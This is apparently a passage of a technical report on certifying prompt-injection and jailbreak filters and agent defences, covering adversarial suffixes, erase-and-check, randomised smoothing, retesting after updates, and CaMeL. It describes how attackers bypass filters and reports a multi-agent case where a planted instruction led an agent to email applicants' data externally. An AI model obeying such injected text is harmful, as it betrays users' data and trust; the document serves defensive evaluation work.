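For a hosted filter, the laboratory could save time by asking the developer for the weights. Smart-card evaluators do something similar with "open samples", which are cards that let them load their own test programs or bypass some of the protections. ENISA requires them to give such an attack two scores. The first is for the estimated effort an attacker would need without the open sample. The second is for the effort the evaluators spent, plus up to 9 points for obtaining the sample. The lower score usually counts.

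ENISA also asks about "sibling products", products already on the market that share features with the one under test but have fewer protections. A hosted filter may have a sibling if its developer made it by further training a model that anyone can download. An attacker could search for an addition on the public model, without a query limit, and then try it on the hosted filter. The laboratory should attempt this, because if it works, the query limit provides very little protection.

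The report should also state how often a successful addition works on other inputs. To measure this, the evaluators would take each addition they found, attach it unchanged to blocked pages that played no part in the search, and count how many get through. If an addition takes *C* attempts to find and works on a share *r* of other pages, an attacker who then uses it on *n* pages needs, on average:

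attempts per successful page = (*C* + *n*) / (*r* × *n*)

Suppose the addition that took 20,000 queries to find works on 40% of other pages, close to the 43% in Liu and colleagues' test. Using it on 10,000 pages would take 7.5 attempts per success, including the search. An addition that works on only one page would take 20,000. A high *r* can therefore matter more than a large *C*, and a certificate that reports only the effort of finding an attack would not show this.

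Evaluators would also need a fixed amount of time, or the results would depend on how long each laboratory kept trying. A European standard, EN 17640, already sets out a method for fixed-time security evaluation. It defines evaluators' skill levels, estimates the work for each task and includes a way to calculate attack potential (iTeh Standards, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, 2022). For comparison, ENISA expects testing a new smart-card chip at the highest level to take about three person-months.

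### Ratings that go out of date

A critic could object that all of these ratings would soon be out of date. An attack that takes an expert three weeks in March may take a beginner an hour in September, but the certificate would still show the March rating.

Existing schemes have this problem. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security tells evaluators to repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if it is 30 or more days old when they finish the evaluation report. Common Criteria evaluators assessing a product built from certified components have to reconsider an old weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. Smart-card evaluators stop awarding points for the work of inventing a new kind of attack after a date set by the certification body, so an unchanged chip can score lower after that date.

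The objection is a good reason not to rely on a label such as "High", which combines estimates of skill and equipment that may be wrong within months. It applies less to a statement such as "attackers who saw only the filter's verdicts bypassed it in 34 of 100 tasks within 500 attempts in August". That statement remains true as a record of the test, and another laboratory can repeat the test with the same limit on attempts.

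Suppose a laboratory repeats the test on the same filter a year later, with a newer attack program and 100 new tasks of the same kind. If the attackers' successes rise from 34 to 70, the filter has become much easier to bypass, and the certifier can act on that result. A rise from 34 to 40 could easily be chance.

The laboratory should also rerun the original attack program, to check that any change comes from better attacks and not from a different choice of tasks. It can do this only if it kept a working copy and any hosted AI model the program relied on hasn't been withdrawn or updated. At least one attack program in the first test should therefore use a model that the laboratory can store.

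A fixed number of attempts costs an attacker less as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 90%, someone who could afford 500 attempts per task can now afford 5,000. A retest should therefore repeat the original number of attempts for comparison, then extend the curve to the number the same money now buys.

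## Mathematical guarantees against appended text

A retest covers only the attacks that somebody thinks to try. For some filters, a developer can prove that no added text within a stated limit will change the filter's decision from "block" to "allow". Researchers call such a proof a robustness certificate. It is a mathematical result about a procedure, not a document from a certification body, though a certification body could rely on it.

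There are 10^100 possible additions of 20 tokens, too many to check one by one. The best-known methods instead run the filter on many altered copies of the input and prove a guarantee about the combined verdict. They treat the filter as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on how the language model works internally.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a method called erase-and-check. The developer first chooses *d*, the length in tokens of the longest addition to cover. For each input, the software then does the following:

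1. It asks the filter to judge the whole input.
2. It removes the last token and asks again, and repeats this until it has removed *d* tokens.
3. It blocks the input if the filter judges any of these *d* + 1 versions harmful.

Suppose the filter blocks a page *x*, and an attacker appends text *a* of *k* tokens, where *k* is at most *d*. After the software removes *k* tokens from *x* + *a*, what remains is *x*. The filter blocks *x*, so the software blocks *x* + *a*.

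The proof holds whatever *a* contains, so 21 verdicts cover every addition of up to 20 tokens. It assumes that the filter always gives the same verdict on *x*. For filters whose verdicts vary, Kumar and colleagues prove that the chance of blocking *x* + *a* is at least the chance of blocking *x*.

A laboratory could therefore measure resistance to appended text without attacking the filter. It would check that the code runs the filter on every shortened version, then test the filter on plain attacks. In the invented certificate for the browser's filter, 2 of 628 fixed attacks got through, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate was 1.0%. If the filter ran inside erase-and-check at the same threshold, that limit would still hold whatever 20 tokens an attacker appended to those attacks.

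The code check matters because removing the added tokens must restore the original text, *x*, exactly. The tokenizer may merge the last letters of *x* and the first letters of the addition into one token, in which case removing whole tokens cannot recover *x*. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that even an extra space can change how text is divided into tokens. Removing characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem but require more verdicts.

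Kumar and colleagues tried Llama 2 as one filter, with a prompt asking whether a request was harmful, and trained DistilBERT, a small encoder, as the other. Llama 2 blocked 92% of 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT blocked all 120 in its test set. The proof guarantees that erase-and-check will block at least these shares after an attacker appends up to *d* tokens. With *d* set to 20, the Llama 2 version allowed 97% of harmless requests and the DistilBERT version allowed 98%.

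The guarantee from erase-and-check made a large difference to DistilBERT. Without erase-and-check, a search program got every harmful request past the filter by adding 20 tokens.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Both models are old, and the harmful requests were direct, averaging about 16 tokens. DistilBERT was also trained on 400 requests from the same collection. A perfect score on 120 requests is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%, and the rate could be much higher for other kinds of request.

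### What the guarantee costs

With *d* = 20, the filter has to judge 21 versions of each input. At Prompt Guard 2's 92 milliseconds per text, that takes 1.9 seconds if it judges them one at a time.

The extra verdicts also give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the share of harmless inputs blocked is:

1 − 0.99^21 = 19%

To bring this back to 1%, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per verdict. That requires a higher threshold, which makes the filter block fewer attacks even when no text is appended. The guarantee covers only the attacks that the filter still blocks in that form.

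The 19% figure is only a rough guide, because errors on overlapping versions of the same text are not independent. Kumar and colleagues measured losses of only 2% to 3%, but they had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless requests and told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short or incomplete. A developer who adds erase-and-check to an existing filter without such preparation may do worse.

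The cost rises steeply if the attacker can write in more places. To cover one block of up to *d* tokens inserted anywhere in an input of *n* tokens, the software has to remove every possible block in turn. Including the whole input, the number of versions is:

*nd* − *d*(*d* − 1)/2 + 1

For a page of 1,000 tokens and *d* = 20, this takes 19,811 verdicts, or about half an hour with Prompt Guard 2. Covering two separate blocks would take roughly 200 million verdicts. If the attacker can scatter single tokens, the software has to try every combination of positions. Covering six scattered tokens in a 100-token input takes about 1.27 billion verdicts. Even on requests averaging 14 tokens, Kumar and colleagues' faster filter took 28 seconds per request to cover six scattered tokens.

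Whoever writes a web page can add text on both sides of the injected instruction. If the additions come only before or after the original text *x*, the browser's maker can use a version of the check that needs less computation. It removes up to 20 tokens from each end, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 filter verdicts. But if *x* is the injected instruction alone, the rest of the page counts as added text and is usually far longer than 20 tokens.

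The maker could also reverse the procedure and have the filter judge every passage of up to 30 tokens separately. Any passage of that length that the filter blocks on its own would then stay blocked, however much text surrounded it. A 1,000-token page would need 29,565 verdicts, and many harmless pages contain a passage that looks like an injected instruction out of context.

Erase-and-check blocks an input if any version it checks looks harmful, so it can cover additions as long as *d*. Kumar and colleagues prove that if it blocked an input only when most versions looked harmful, it could not guarantee anything for additions longer than *d*/2. They accept the greater risk of false alarms because a chatbot user has little reason to make a harmless request look harmful. This argument is weaker for web pages, because someone could leave a comment on a rival shop's page to make the browser's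 filter block it. Erase-and-check would not prevent this.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs far fewer filter verdicts to cover text added anywhere in the input. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the filter on each, and decides by the share judged malicious. The alterations can be deletions, blanks or replacement words.

Deletion gives the simplest proof for added text. Suppose the software deletes each token with probability *p*, and *q*(*x*) is the chance that the filter judges a randomly shortened copy of *x* malicious. An attacker adds *r* tokens anywhere in the page. With probability *p*^*r*, the software happens to delete all of them, and the copy is then one that it could equally have made from *x*. So:

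*q*(*x* + *a*) ≥ *p*^*r* × *q*(*x*)

If the software blocks a page whenever this chance is at least *s*, the page stays blocked as long as *p*^*r* × *q*(*x*) ≥ *s*, wherever the tokens are added.

The inequality is a special case of a result by Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*. Their guarantee covers edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. For any mixture of *r* edits, they prove that:

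*q*(altered input) ≥ *q*(*x*) − 1 + *p*^*r*

A higher deletion rate makes the guarantee larger but leaves the filter less to read. Suppose the filter judges 99% of the copies of a malicious 1,000-token page malicious. The deletion rate and the blocking rule then determine how many added tokens the guarantee covers:

| Tokens deleted | Tokens left, on average | Additions covered if half the copies must look malicious | Additions covered if 5% is enough |
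|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 6 | 28 |
| 99% | 10 | 67 | 297 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 136 | 595 |

The last two rows are unrealistic for text, because no filter could reliably recognise an injected instruction from five or ten scattered words. Lowering the blocking threshold to 5% helps a great deal, but then a harmless page gets through only if the filter flags fewer than one in 20 of its copies as malicious.

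Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware, where the inputs are much longer. On one collection of Windows programs, their detector deleted 99.5% of each file's bytes and still classified 96.5% of files correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector. The median guarantee covered 137 bytes of edits, about 0.06% of the file. For 91% of the files, the detector was right and no edit of up to 128 bytes could change its answer.

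Raising the deletion rate to 99.9% increased the median guarantee to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%. On a second collection, accuracy fell to 86.9% at a deletion rate of 99%, and the median guarantee was 68 bytes. Changing the decision rule to favour "malicious" worked better on the first collection, where it raised the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

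A guarantee of 128 bytes is useful against some evasion. Huang and colleagues ran a common set of malware-detection rules and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could often evade those rules with small edits. But malware authors can append far more than 128 bytes, and four of the six published attacks they tried made edits well beyond what the method could guarantee. The method still had the lowest attack success rate on four of the six attacks.

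The software can't try every possible deletion, so it estimates *q*(*x*) from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Huang and colleagues used roughly 1,000 verdicts per file. Prompt Guard 2 would take about a minute and a half to produce that many, unless it processed many copies at once.

The guarantees for language-model filters are much smaller than those for malware detectors. Chen and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to filters for harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the filter, they could guarantee its verdict against an average of 2.02 token replacements anywhere in the request. The average was 6.41 with Llama-3-8B as the filter and an attacker who could alter only a reserved area at the end of the request.

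Chen and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows only the filter's average score on altered copies of the original input, no method can guarantee more than theirs for the same kind of alteration. A larger guarantee therefore needs either a filter that is more accurate on altered text or a proof that uses some other fact about the filter.

Other recent work tries to improve the tradeoff between protection and damage to the text. *AdaptDel* (2025) also deletes tokens, but at a rate that can adapt, so software could, for instance, delete a larger share of a long page than of a short one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) lets the developer set how many tokens each copy keeps. It notes that keeping fewer tokens makes a copy more likely to exclude the attacker's, but makes the remaining text harder for the model to classify. *CluCERT* (2025)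 replaces masked words with words of similar meaning. Its guarantee covers changes to a few words, so a developer couldn't cite it as protection against an added paragraph.

### Proofs, assumptions and measurements

Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version of erase-and-check that classifies only a random 30% of the shortened inputs. It caught more than 90% of the attacks their search program produced, but it has no such guarantee. The original request is in that sample only about 30% of the time, so most of the detections must come from other shortened inputs that happened to be classified as harmful, and a different attack might leave none of these.

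Some defences have a proof that depends on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote on the protected model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that changing 10% of the characters in machine-generated suffixes could cut their success rate to below 1%. The original guarantee assumed that a suffix always stops working after a certain number of changes. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) allows a small probability that it still works after that many changes. Someone has to estimate that probability from known attacks, and a new attack may be more likely to keep working.

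In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested attacks that don't fit the guarantees' assumptions. They sent 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play scenarios, to six open models. On average, the models complied 13.33% of the time with no defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.16% with erase-and-check. The erase-and-check figure was the same whether the software could remove 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

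This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' proof, because the harmful meaning ran through the whole prompt and removing the end didn't uncover a plain request that the filter would recognise. The averages need some caution, though, because one model that had refused everything complied with 11% of prompts once erase-and-check was in place, even though the defence can only block more prompts. Random variation in the responses or a difference in the set-up probably contributed.

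Random alterations can also make a defence look stronger than anyone has proved it to be. Chen and colleagues attacked several defences for chat models with a search program that had full knowledge of each one. Defences without randomness failed almost every time, but models protected by three randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues doubt that these defences are really that robust, because the attacker could use 20 tokens, enough to change the meaning of a request completely. They think the randomness mainly confused the search. An evaluator who saw only the 88% might rate a defence highly because the attack program handled noise poorly.

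| Defence | Evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | Proof | Any addition of up to *d* tokens at the end of an input that the filter blocks |
| RS-Del | Proof, with a stated confidence | Any *r* edits to an input that the filter classifies correctly |
| SmoothLLM | Proof that needs an assumption about the attack | Endings that stop working after enough character changes |
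| Erase-and-check on a random 30% of versions | Measurement | The attacks that the researchers tried |

Researchers can also try to prove properties of a filter's internal calculations. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three filters to detect toxic text. For each of 10,000 harmful examples, they recorded the list of numbers that each filter computed just before its verdict. They drew boxes around these lists and calculated the lowest toxicity score in each box. Every box contained points that the filter would classify as harmless.

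Those points don't prove that an attacker can bypass the filters, because a point in a box may not correspond to any text, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert one back into a prompt. A box without such points wouldn't give a guarantee about appended text either, unless someone also proved that every permitted addition keeps the page inside the box. For the largest filter, a single box contained only 23% of new harmful examples even without an attack.

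### Where bounded guarantees stop

The guarantees from erase-and-check and smoothing apply only if the filter judges the original input correctly. In the browser example, the filter must block the planted line before the author adds anything. But an author who writes the whole page can try different wordings until the filter misses one, and neither method guarantees that the filter will block that page.

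A filter with a good published score can still perform poorly on new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate filter overall scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. If a developer measured certified accuracy only on the public prompts, the certificate would be correct for those prompts but would greatly overstate the filter's protection against new attacks.

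An attacker can just as easily escape the guarantee by appending more text than it covers. If a filter has *d* = 20, 21 tokens are enough, and the operator of a website can add thousands. The maker of a customer-service chatbot might limit messages to 50 tokens, which would make a bounded guarantee more relevant, but the maker of a browser can't impose such a limit on web pages.

Some small edits should change the filter's verdict. Huang and colleagues give the example of replacing "loves" with "hates", a single edit that reverses a sentence's meaning. Suppose a security newsletter quotes an injected instruction and then tells readers, in fewer than 20 tokens, that it is a scam. If the filter blocks the text up to the end of the quotation, erase-and-check must block the whole newsletter despite the warning, because its guarantee covers honest additions as well as misleading ones.

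For these reasons, a mathematical guarantee is most useful in products where the attacker can add only a little text and the forbidden content is hard to reword, such as an exact command or a known piece of code.

### Vassilev's impossibility argument

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, concludes that for every finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. According to NIST's announcement, an attacker only has to find that prompt.

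The argument builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Roughly, the theorem shows that if a set of mathematical rules is consistent, can express arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then some true statements cannot be proved from it. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

Vassilev's 2025 preprint gives the proof. It treats a guardrail as a checker, which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. An organisation's policy makes some prompts unacceptable. If prompts can have any length, there are infinitely many unacceptable ones, because adding harmless text to one produces another. The proof then goes as follows:

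1. Take an unacceptable prompt *x* and the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*".
2. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some *x*. A program could search through all prompts and proofs, find the first such *x*, and output it.
4. Apart from storing the number *n*, this program has a fixed length, so for a large enough *n* it is shorter than *n*.
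5. A program shorter than *n* would then output *x*, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never verify it for any *x*.

This is a sound argument about program lengths, provided that the checker never accepts a false statement and a program can list the unacceptable prompts. But it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. It shows that the checker can't verify that *x* has no short program, which is different from showing that it can't verify that *x* is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the programs that could output it.

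The simplest counterexample is a filter that blocks everything. No prompt gets past it, yet it can't prove the statement about program lengths either. A less trivial example is a policy that forbids only certain phrases, which a phrase list enforces perfectly even though Chaitin's result applies to that policy too.

Real policies forbid harmful meaning, which no phrase list captures, and a useful filter has to let ordinary prompts through. A defender of the argument could raise both points, but the proof relies on neither. As written, step 3 also requires a program that lists every unacceptable prompt up to a given length. Anyone with that program could use it as a perfect filter by checking whether a new prompt was on the list.

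Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which limit prompt length. The fixed length in step 4 then matters, because the search program has to contain the checker. Prompt Guard 2's 86 million parameters take up about 1.4 billion bits at 16 bits each, so *n* would have to exceed 1.4 billion bits for the search program to be shorter than *n*. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 32 million bits, at Vassilev's average of four characters per token. A program can output any prompt by storing it in full, so no million-token prompt needs a program anywhere near 1.4 billion bits long. The statement in step 1 would therefore be false for every prompt, and the contradiction would disappear.

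The conclusion may still be true of most language-model filters in use. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks support it better than the theorem does, because they produced prompts that got past every filter tested. Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that he recommends constant searching for new attacks, regular updates and preparation to limit the damage. The aim is for finding another bypass to take more resources than attackers have, which an evaluator could track with an effort curve.

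A bounded guarantee can still hold even if every filter has a prompt that defeats it. Suppose the browser's filter blocks one planted line but misses another with different wording. The second line defeats the filter, as Vassilev predicts, but erase-and-check still guarantees that the first line stays blocked with any 20 tokens appended, because its proof covers only inputs that the filter blocks on their own.

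## What a certificate covers when the model or the system changes

Erase-and-check protects only against inputs that the filter blocks when no adversarial text has been added to them. If a retrained filter misses an injected instruction in that form, the guarantee no longer covers that instruction. Measured bypass rates may also stop being accurate after an update, because they describe only the configuration that the laboratory tested.

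### What determines a filter's behaviour

Six parts of the product determine whether a page gets through:

| Part | How a change could alter the result |
|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining can make the filter miss attacks it used to block |
| Tokenizer | The same page becomes a different series of tokens, so its score may change |
| Prompt or policy text | One edited sentence can change what a prompted judge treats as an attack |
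| Threshold | A higher threshold lets more attacks through, and a lower one blocks more harmless pages |
| Input length and chunking | A shorter limit can cut off the planted line, and a new boundary can split it |
| Code that acts on the verdict | The filter returns "block", but the product only shows a warning and passes the page on |

Changing any of the six can void a test result, because the laboratory measured them working together. An evaluator also can't judge the effect of a change from its size. Moving the threshold changes only one number but can shift both error rates. Retraining may alter all 86 million parameters of a small filter and leave nearly every verdict unchanged.

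The developer could calculate a single hash over all these files and settings and print it on the certificate. A customer who runs the filter on its own servers could then recalculate the hash after every update. A customer of a hosted filter can't do this, because the files stay on the developer's servers. The developer may retrain the model overnight, or send different customers to different versions under the same product name.

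A certificate for such a service would be hard to rely on unless the developer offered a numbered version and promised not to change it. The customer could partly check that promise by sending the same 300 texts every day and comparing the verdicts. If an update changed the verdict on 1% of similar texts, this check would detect the change about 95% of the time. The check could easily miss an update that affected only a rare kind of attack.

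### How Common Criteria handles change

Common Criteria has a procedure called assurance continuity for products that change after certification. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), issued by the board that develops the standard, the developer describes each change in an impact analysis report, and the certifier then decides whether the changes are minor or major. The Swedish certification body CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) cites a newer edition of the CCDB rules, from February 2024.

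After a minor change, the certifier extends the existing certificate to the new version, usually without new laboratory tests. This is called maintenance. According to a Common Criteria maintenance document, Information Security Corporation used a March 2025 impact analysis report to move its CertAgent/Dhuma software from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. A major change requires re-evaluation, in which a laboratory reuses the results that still apply and redoes the rest of the evaluation.

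Maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certification. The scheme addresses these through re-assessment, in which the laboratory attacks the unchanged product again with current methods. The 2021 rules let the company that requested a re-assessment keep the report private. If the product fails and the company publishes the report, the certificate stays valid, but the public can see the lower level of resistance. If the company doesn't publish, the certifier moves the certificate to an archive.

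The EU's Common Criteria scheme is stricter. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), the certifier should withdraw the certificate after a failed re-assessment and may issue a new one with a different scope.

Experts have disagreed about whether a security fix is a minor or major change. jtsec, a security evaluation company, argued that a typical fix matches none of the examples of major changes in the international rules. Those rules state that a bug fix could be either. The 2025 EU regulation lists a change that resolves an exploitable vulnerability among its examples of major changes. A filter retrained to stop a known bypass would fit that description well.

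Small updates can also add up to a large change. IPA, which runs the Japanese scheme, asks developers to check the total change from the version first certified as well as the latest step. The cumulative check is essential for a filter. If each weekly retraining raised the bypass rate by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison would look alarming, but the rate would be about five points higher after a year.

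### Cryptographic modules and malware signatures

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST's validation programme lists the version and operating environment on the certificate. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated August 2026) explains that a patched version loses validated status because nobody has tested the changed code.

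NIST nevertheless strongly recommends patching. It advises agencies to deal with a known risk first, then have the developer submit the new version for expedited validation. This faster process covers security fixes and flaws with a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018) describes the work by vendors, laboratories and NIST that led to it.

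Under the previous edition of the standard, a laboratory handled such a fix by running regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that worked before. NIST waived its fee and kept the certificate's original expiry date, according to atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020). If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts changed, the developer needed what amounted to a new validation. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) also has separate routes for full submissions, updates and CVE fixes.

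A 30% limit on changes makes little sense for a retrained filter, because the change could be 100% if measured by the number of altered weights and zero if measured by lines of code. A better measure would be the share of the filter's verdicts that changed on a large, confidential set of texts.

Malware scanners have an older solution to the problem of certifying a product that keeps changing. They detect known malware by matching patterns called signatures, and developers constantly send out new signatures without replacing the program that searches for them. A laboratory can certify that program and check that it accepts updates only from the developer, without testing every signature. A new signature can cause false alarms, but adding it doesn't stop the scanner from detecting what the old ones matched. Retraining a filter can make it miss attacks it used to catch, because the new weights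 replace the old ones.

### Retraining a filter after a new bypass

Suppose a researcher reports a paragraph that gets blocked pages past version 3.2 of the browser's filter, the version on the invented certificate. The developer adds thousands of pages with similar paragraphs to the training data and produces version 3.3, which blocks the reported examples. The retesting required would depend on which approach the certifier followed:

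| Approach | Retesting of version 3.3 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria maintenance | The developer reruns its own tests and explains why the earlier results still hold | No outsider attacks the new version |
| Common Criteria re-evaluation | A laboratory repeats the error-rate tests and the search for bypasses, but can reuse results on unchanged parts such as logging | Version 3.2 remains the only certified version until the laboratory finishes |
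| FIPS 140 vulnerability route | A laboratory runs regression tests | These may not include a search for new bypasses |
| Malware signature updates | None for each update | Retraining can undo earlier detections |

Only re-evaluation would provide the evidence a buyer needs. The laboratory would have to rerun the 628 fixed attacks on version 3.3. Version 3.2 missed two of them, which put the 95% upper limit on its bypass rate at 1.0%. One more miss could make version 3.3 fail, because three misses would raise the limit to 1.2% and the developer could no longer claim a bypass rate below 1%.

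The laboratory would also have to rerun the filter on the 20,000 harmless pages, because the new training data might have made it block harmless pages that resemble the reported paragraph. It would then repeat the 100 adaptive tasks, with attackers free to rewrite that paragraph. If the attackers still succeeded at 34 tasks, the developer would have removed one bypass without making others harder to find.

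Most of this work is easy to automate. A filter that takes 92 milliseconds per text can process the fixed attacks and harmless pages once in about half an hour. The adaptive test takes longer because it needs skilled attackers, so the laboratory could issue a provisional result after the automated tests and complete the adaptive test within a fixed period.

There is a strong case for releasing the fix before any of this, because once someone publishes the paragraph, a customer who has to use the certified version is exposed until the new certificate arrives. That could take a long time. CMVP, which validates cryptographic modules, reported a significant backlog in June 2022.

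A developer who can change a certified filter at will could submit a strict version for testing and loosen it later when customers complain about blocked pages. Even an honest developer in a hurry might fix one bypass and introduce several others. Customers who never update know the error rates the laboratory measured for their version, but those rates will understate the risk once attackers learn of a bypass.

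The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) offers a compromise by allowing a certificate to cover patches that follow an assessed patch management process. ISO/IEC (2023) has published an extension to Common Criteria for evaluating such processes. For a filter, the value of the process would depend on its conditions, which could include confidential regression tests, a limit on how many verdicts may change, and a deadline for the adaptive test.

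The developer could also run both versions for a while and block a page if either one blocks it. The pair would block everything that version 3.2 blocks alone, so the update couldn't undo an earlier detection. The laboratory would still have to check the new code and measure the false positive rate, which could be as high as the sum of the two versions' rates. Running two models also costs more, and the developer couldn't keep every old version indefinitely.

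### Two filters often miss the same attacks

A company might also combine filters from different developers in the hope that each catches what the other misses. The share of attacks that gets past both is:

joint bypass rate = bypass rate of filter A × share of A's misses that filter B also misses

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of attacks get past both. If 60% of the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second, 3% get past both, which is 12 times as many.

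Two filters are unlikely to miss attacks independently of each other. Developers often train filters on the same public attack collections and start from similar language models, and a well-disguised instruction is hard for any filter to recognise. Two versions of the same filter probably share even more misses. An adaptive attacker will also search for text that both filters miss, as Nasr and colleagues did when they got past several filters used together.

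If two filters are each certified at a 5% bypass rate, the share of attacks that pass both can be anywhere from 0% to 5%. A laboratory therefore has to run both filters on the same attacks to measure this joint rate. If 31 of 628 attacks passed filter A and 19 of those also passed filter B, the joint rate would be 19 / 628, or 3.0%. The laboratory should also count the harmless pages that the pair blocks. If each filter blocks 1% of harmless pages, the pair blocks between 1% and 2%.

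### Properties that hold when the filter fails

A certifier could instead assume that some injected instructions will get through and certify limits on what they can do. This fits the advice of David C, whose post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk in a language model, not remove it.

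The post endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's web page shouldn't be able to send payments from the user's account, because the stranger shouldn't be able to either. David C also advises developers to log failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine their attacks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a product, he advises considering other technology.

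A laboratory could test such a limit without knowing anything about the model. It would replace the model with a test program that requests every forbidden action, such as a payment or an email to a stranger, and confirm that the surrounding software refuses each one. This simulates the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model completely. A passing result would remain valid after the developer retrains the model or the filter, as long as the surrounding software and permissions stay the same.

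The same test applies to human approval. The laboratory can establish that no payment leaves the account until the user confirms it, and that ordinary code fills in the recipient and the amount on the confirmation screen. It can't establish that the user reads the screen, and someone who has to approve 50 harmless actions a day may approve a harmful one out of habit.

### Separating data from commands

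CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never reads the untrusted text.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts the information that the plan needs. It has no tools.
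3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, policies written as ordinary code check these labels and allow or refuse the call.

Suppose a user asks the browser assistant to find a shop's email address on its website and send the shop an order. A hidden instruction on the page can't add a payment to the plan, because the plan is made before the quarantined model reads the page. It could still make that model return the attacker's address instead of the shop's. Stopping this requires a policy, such as asking the user to confirm any address taken from a web page.

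Few attacks have succeeded against CaMeL in tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the AgentDojo benchmark to systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. *CapLite* (2026) tested 15 small models and reports that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, or about 0.14%.

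These percentages partly reflect how weak the attacks were, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 in the first test even without CaMeL. *AutoDojo* (2026), which also uses adaptive attacks, found CaMeL the most effective defence overall. Its attacks generally worked better against defences that use a learned model at runtime to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task.

A certificate for a product built on CaMeL would have to include the policies in the target of evaluation, because they matter as much as the two models. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies, so their results probably differ so much from these because the kinds of attack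 were different.

Even a proof about each component may not cover the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a recruitment system from three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

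The solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. None of the attacks succeeded against this version. A certifier who approved the three agents separately would have missed the problem, so the certificate has to cover the connections between them.

Nikolaou and colleagues show how a certifier might check a broader property. Their software turns an agent's plan into a map of every path the plan could take and checks the map against rules before the agent acts. One rule is that no path may send money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Another is that the agent must not cut a computer off from the network without approval. The map simplifies loops, so the software may reject some safe plans.

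### The cost, and the harms left over

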